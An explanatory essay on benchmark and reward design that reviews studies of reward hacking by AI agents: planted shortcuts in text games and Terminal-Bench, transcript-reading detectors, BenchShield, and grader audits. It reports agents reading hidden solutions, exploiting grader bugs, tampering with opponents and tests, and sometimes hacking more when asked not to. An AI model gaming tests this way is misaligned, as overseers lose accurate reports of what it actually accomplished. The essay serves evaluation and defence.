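*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers of systems in public use keep updating a document that states what the system optimises, why they chose that objective and learning algorithm, and what evidence would prove their assumptions wrong. Model Cards, an existing type of document, describe a trained model at one point in time, which Gilbert and colleagues think is inadequate for a system that changes its surroundings and then learns from the result. For example, a social network that promotes posts likely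 to attract "likes" will have different effects from one that promotes posts likely to attract long comments.

Most of these questions would suit a research benchmark as well, especially one like Meta-World whose rewards have changed.

### Benchmarks without the shaping

Even when the score is separate from the reward, people still design much of the environment. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, call this design environment shaping. It includes the reward, the form of the robot's actions and observations, its starting positions, and rules that end a hopeless episode early.

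For example, an unshaped action space would let the policy set the force of each motor directly. In the code for one simulated robot hand, the policy instead chooses target positions. The program fits these to the range of each joint, smooths them over time and then calculates the force as 3 × (target − current position) − 0.1 × speed. The designers had to choose each of these steps and both constants.

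Park and colleagues removed one kind of shaping at a time from three simulated robots, trained new agents, and evaluated them all in an environment with no shaping:

| Shaping removed | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Dense reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Action space | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
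| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | Not tested | −2,516 |

The humanoid kept about 70 percent of its score without the dense reward but lost almost all of it without the shaped actions or observations. A study that varied only the reward would have missed most of the human contribution. The shaping didn't always help, since the robot hand scored more than three times as much when it was trained with a single goal.

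Park and colleagues want benchmarks to offer unshaped versions of their tasks, with human-shaped versions as a baseline, and to measure the total resources needed to get a robot to work. At present, an algorithm benefits from months of other people's design work, which the benchmark score doesn't include, so an algorithm that didn't need that work might score no better than its rivals.

Human effort is hard to count fairly. BASALT partly addressed this by retraining the leading agents itself, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback. But the feedback limit covered only what people provided during retraining. KAIROS had also used about 82,000 human-labelled images, which at one second per image would be nearly 23 hours of work outside the limit. Time spent writing scripts didn't count either.

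### Objections to a separate task score

The compute these protocols require is a serious objection for anyone training large models, where even one run may take a lot of it. The objection is weaker for small environments. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards in a gridworld, many times more runs than the crossed design needs. For larger tasks, a benchmark's maintainers could run the full comparison once and publish every result, so that newcomers would only need to do the runs with a new algorithm.

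Researchers can train with any dense reward and use the task metric only for the final score. This answers another objection, that many task metrics are too sparse to learn from. The robot hand scored 0 with a sparse reward, for example, and a benchmark can't rank methods that all score zero.

Sometimes every agent fails at the task even with a good dense reward. They should then all score zero, but researchers may still want to know which agent came closest. Pairwise judging can help, because a judge can prefer one unfinished house to another. It works less well when the attempts are almost equally bad, as the many draws in 2021 suggest. A benchmark could also report intermediate stages, such as whether the robot grasped the object, as long as it keeps them separate from the success rate.

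The strongest objection to these protocols is that the task metric is also a proxy. A person has to design R* too, and Leike and colleagues warn that each of their performance functions fits one environment and may not carry over to others. Human judges see only a video, so they could prefer a house that looks sound from the front to one that has all its walls. Researchers who know the metric can also tune their algorithms to it. Leike and colleagues say that an agent trained with access to R* would not count as progress.

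Separate measures are still useful, because an exploit then goes unnoticed only if it inflates both. The protection depends on how independent the measures are. In the tomato environment, R is based on what the agent sees and R* on the actual state of the plants, so the bucket affects only R. If the designer had calculated both from the agent's camera, the two scores would have agreed while the tomatoes dried out.

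## Planted shortcuts and audits of graders

Most benchmarks for language-model agents have only the grader's result, without the hidden scores used in the gridworlds, so a run that passes without completing the task looks the same as one that completes it.

Someone has to detect the hacking in another way, and that detector will make mistakes too. Suppose a share h of all runs involve reward hacking. If a detector flags a share s of the hacked runs and a share f of the honest ones, then

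share of runs flagged = s × h + f × (1 − h)

If 10 percent of runs are hacked (h), and the detector flags 63 percent of those (s) and 5 percent of the rest (f), it flags 6.3 + 4.5 = 10.8 percent of all runs. This is close to the true rate only because the missed hacks and false alarms happen to nearly cancel out. The detector misses more than a third of the hacked runs, and about two in five of the runs it flags are not hacked.

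Researchers have tried planting a shortcut and using a program to record when agents take it, having a language model read transcripts of the agents' work, and checking the grading system itself.

### Text games with planted shortcuts

For *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in 21 text games from the existing TextArena collection. They gave the agent a simulated file system alongside each game. In single-player games, the file system could contain the solution or a copy of the game's code with a deliberate bug. In two-player games, it could contain the opponent's private instructions or a file that inserted text into what the opponent saw.

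Each shortcut has a rule that takes the agent's latest observation and action and returns 1 if the action uses the shortcut and 0 if not. The software that contains the shortcuts receives every action, so it can apply the rule without anyone reading a transcript. In the main comparison, a run was three games in a row, and it counted as hacked if the rule returned 1 at least once. Longer runs are therefore more likely to count as hacked. An agent with a 10 percent chance of cheating in each game would cheat at least once in 27 percent of three-game runs.

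| Model | Read solution | Used bug | Read opponent's instructions | Altered opponent's input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
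| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% | 2.9% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 28.6% | 0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 26.5% | 2.9% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

The models' ranking depends heavily on which shortcut is measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bug least often but altered the opponent's input far more often than any other model. The samples are also small. Each rate in the bug column comes from five runs of each of five games, so one run can change it by 4 percentage points.

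In further experiments with five of the models, hacking generally became more common as the games became harder, for example when agents had fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. Telling agents to play fair and avoid hacks reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Telling them that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference.

A hack rate depends on how well the shortcut is hidden, as well as on the model. In Roth and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the solution in every run when their instructions gave its location, and in no run when they had to look for it.

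### Terminal-Bench with the answers left in view

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of realistic programming tasks. Each task comes with a reference solution and a set of tests. A script copies both into a folder the agent can open and adds software that logs every attempt to read or change them. After the run, the grading program checks the log. The script converted all 89 tasks automatically, without changing the original instructions or tests.

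Five models attempted each task once under each of five conditions, which differed only in a sentence or two added to the instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Added instruction | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 34.5% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any unintended way to solve the task | 17.4% | 15.9% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
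| Avoid using a possible information leak | 2.3% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access solution or test files | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second row the most realistic, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but usually doesn't know which loopholes exist. That request roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini's rate rose from 41 of 86 runs to 52 of 87. The increase could be chance, but the request didn't have the intended effect on Gemini.

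The first row is harder to interpret. According to Roth and colleagues, a note in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the published text of the note only explains what the files are for. So in runs without an added instruction, nobody had told the agents to leave the files alone. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The log records this run the same way as one in which an agent copies the solution and doesn't mention it.

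### What a planted shortcut can measure

Every detection reflects an actual access to the planted files, because the software logs the access directly instead of inferring it from what the agent wrote. But it monitors only those files, so an agent that exploits a weakness in the original tests counts as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a lower bound on reward hacking.

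The 17 percent rate is a lower bound on reward hacking only if every access counts as reward hacking. An agent might open the files while exploring and then solve the task itself, a problem that Roth and colleagues acknowledged in their work on text games. The bound also applies only to the converted tasks, not to ordinary Terminal-Bench runs. The original Terminal-Bench doesn't keep the answers in an open folder, so some agents that read them in the converted tasks might have worked honestly in the original.

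A planted answer file imitates an accidental leak well, but it is less like a weak test, which an agent has to recognise as weak and then work out how to exploit. Roth and colleagues compared their results with those from two other benchmarks, using the same models except Gemini. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and agents can pass only by ignoring it, all four models hacked 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another programming benchmark, none hacked more than 2 percent. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four with planted files but least often on ImpossibleBench.

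These differences suggest that models don't have a single tendency to hack that one planted shortcut could measure. Planted shortcuts are better suited to comparing one model under different instructions, as in the table above, because the opportunity to cheat stays the same.

### Models that read transcripts

A model that reads transcripts can look for exploits nobody planted. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well this works. Its dataset, TRACE, contains 517 transcripts of programming sessions, 268 with reward hacking and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts using a list of 54 kinds of exploit, and three software engineers reviewed them. Because the exploits were invented, they may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

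Six models judged the transcripts one at a time or in groups of five or ten. The best, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45 percent for single transcripts and 63 percent when it could compare them. The paper's introduction suggests that this rate is the share of hacks found.

However, Deshpande and colleagues define the detection rate as a macro F1 score, which also depends on false accusations. An F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases found:

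F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 score for finding hacked transcripts and the F1 score for finding honest ones. It is not the share of hacked transcripts found, and many combinations of errors can produce the same score. With the mix of transcripts in TRACE, a detector that never flags an honest transcript scores 63 percent if it finds 35 of every 100 hacked ones, and 45 percent if it finds 12. A detector that finds every hacked transcript also scores 63 percent if it wrongly flags about two thirds of the honest ones.

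The number of missed hacks is probably above 37, because false positives seem to have been uncommon. In a sample that Deshpande and colleagues examined, the three best models all wrongly flagged the same honest transcript only 3.5 percent of the time, although each may have wrongly flagged others on its own. Claude Opus 4.5 had no false positives when it judged transcripts one at a time, but it found very few hacks.

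The models often excused an exploit if the user in the transcript had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it did. They were better at recognising changes to tests than exploits that depended on the purpose of the task. They were also better at naming the kind of exploit when most of the other transcripts in the group were honest. If this also holds in training, comparing attempts will help least when most of them are hacks.

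### Records kept outside the transcript

A transcript can also lack the evidence needed to decide a case. It may show that an agent changed a file but not whether the grader later read that file. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects evidence from the software that runs the benchmark.

Before a run, BenchShield examines the task's files and settings for ways to cheat. It uses taint analysis, a computer security technique that marks information from a particular source and traces where it could go. For instance, BenchShield checks whether hidden answers could reach the agent, and whether anything the agent controls could reach the grader except through the permitted submission. It also looks for graders that treat a crash as a pass.

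During the run, the system records details such as file changes, the inputs to the grader and the source of the final score. Language models then judge what can't be determined from these records, such as whether the agent worked out a result or copied it. Their judgements can affect the verdict but can't change the records.

BenchShield gives each run one of four verdicts, separate from whether it passed the task. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs:

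| Type of run | No problem found | Shortcut available, no evidence of use | Shortcut used or attempted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no shortcut used | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, shortcut available | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Hacked | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

The reported accuracy of 96 percent excludes the 18 undecided runs. Counting them as errors lowers it to 84 percent (121 of 144). The test was also somewhat artificial, because the first row came from running reference solutions, the honest agents in the second row received guidance towards an honest solution, and the hacked runs replayed known exploits.

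For comparison, a language model given only the task, transcript and result missed 65 percent of hacked runs and flagged 62.5 percent of honest ones. At those error rates, it would flag fewer runs as hacking became more common, from about 60 percent of runs when a tenth are hacked to 49 percent when half are. It did worse than random guessing, so the sample was probably unusually difficult or the prompt poor, and the result doesn't show that reading transcripts is generally useless.

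### Why 69 percent is not a hacking rate

Zheng and colleagues also report that 314 of 456 transcripts (69 percent) contained reward hacking, and say that this confirms the scale of the problem. The transcripts came from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, but Zheng and colleagues don't say they selected them at random. They required complete records for each run, and a contributor proposed a label before three people reviewed it. The collection also includes exploits that someone had deliberately provoked.

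| Source | Public runs | Transcripts selected | With reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 23,648 | 55 | 48 |
| ClawsBench | 7,834 | 18 | 14 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Not given | 383 | 252 |

The collection contains 62 hacked runs out of the 31,482 in SkillsBench and ClawsBench, or 0.2 percent. The true rate could be much higher, because the rest of those runs aren't in the collection. The 69 percent therefore describes the selected transcripts and can't be used to estimate how often agents hack.

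The collection is more useful for studying how exploits happen, and it gives another reason to doubt that planted shortcuts resemble natural ones. The typical first attempt at an exploit came 60 percent of the way through a run, after the agent had done some legitimate work. In the converted Terminal-Bench tasks, half of the first accesses to the planted files came within the first quarter of the run. Agents probably find an open folder while looking around, but turn to other exploits after a problem proves difficult. The two studies used different tasks and definitions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

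Zheng and colleagues also estimated that running the grader in a separate environment would have prevented the exploits in 82 to 95 percent of the affected tasks for four kinds of weakness, including exposed answers and graders that the agent could alter. No form of isolation helped when the grader accepted failed runs or tested for the wrong thing.

### A checklist for benchmark designers

Those remaining faults are in the benchmark's design, and a designer can look for them before testing any agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist for finding them, based on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of errors. The first part covers task validity, meaning an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The second covers outcome validity, meaning the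 grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The third covers how openly the designers report remaining problems.

They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting. They then measured how much some of the faults could change a score:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on score |
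|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could change the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent could pass impossible tasks by doing nothing | 38% for an agent that did nothing |
| KernelBench | Random tests varied too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked model as judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

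An agent that does nothing scored 38 percent on τ-bench, higher than the 35 percent scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. Running such an agent is an easy way to test a benchmark, as with the hopper that earns 1,000 points by standing still. But the 38 percentage points aren't an error in every agent's score, because an agent that recognises an impossible request and refuses it deserves to pass.

The OSWorld error is also a maximum. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, or 28 percent, so an agent would lose 28 points only if it could otherwise have solved all 13.

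Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites with known security flaws. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in a log but didn't check that the command had run, which had raised the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. For another, agents could reach a server that was supposed to be inaccessible, and blocking that access lowered the success rate by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues noticed the second fault because agents passed that check suspiciously often.

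Such errors can change rankings as well as scores. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found weak tests had put 24 percent of the top 50 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in the wrong position. A checklist covers only the kinds of fault its writers thought of, so a benchmark that passes still needs a way to detect new exploits.

### How to count a detected hack

Once a benchmark detects a hack, its designers have to decide what to do with the run. METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much this choice can change one model's score. It can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Model A solves 50 easy tasks without hacking, hacks 30 of the hard ones, and solves 2 of the other 10 hard ones. Model B solves 50 easy tasks and 8 hard ones, and never hacks.

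| Treatment of hacked runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 82% | 58% |
| Discard | 74% | 58% |
| Count as failures | 52% | 58% |

Discarding the hacked runs puts A ahead because it removes most of the hard tasks from A's score but none from B's. The "hack-free win rate" that Roth and colleagues report for the text games has the same problem. It is the share of games won among those without a detected hack, and they found that agents hack more when games are harder, so it excludes hard games more often than easy ones.

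A benchmark should therefore count a detected hack as a failure in its main score and report the hack rate separately. The main score then shows how many tasks the agent completed by permitted means. Like METR's usual rule, this may understate ability, but the agent gains nothing from a detected hack. The separate rate distinguishes a model that hacks 30 tasks from one that fails 30 without hacking.

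Discarding results makes sense when the task is broken, such as when it depended on a website that had changed. The benchmark should then remove the task for every model, so that all scores cover the same tasks.

For benchmarks with planted shortcuts, the hack rate should be the main result, because opening a planted file doesn't prove that the agent needed it. Researchers can measure ability on the original tasks, without the planted files.

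When a detector can't classify some runs, the score and hack rate are best reported as ranges. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 50 are honest passes, 20 are detected hacks, 10 are passes with too little evidence to judge and 20 are ordinary failures. If the detector missed no hacks, the score is between 50 and 60 percent, and the hack rate is between 20 and 30 percent.
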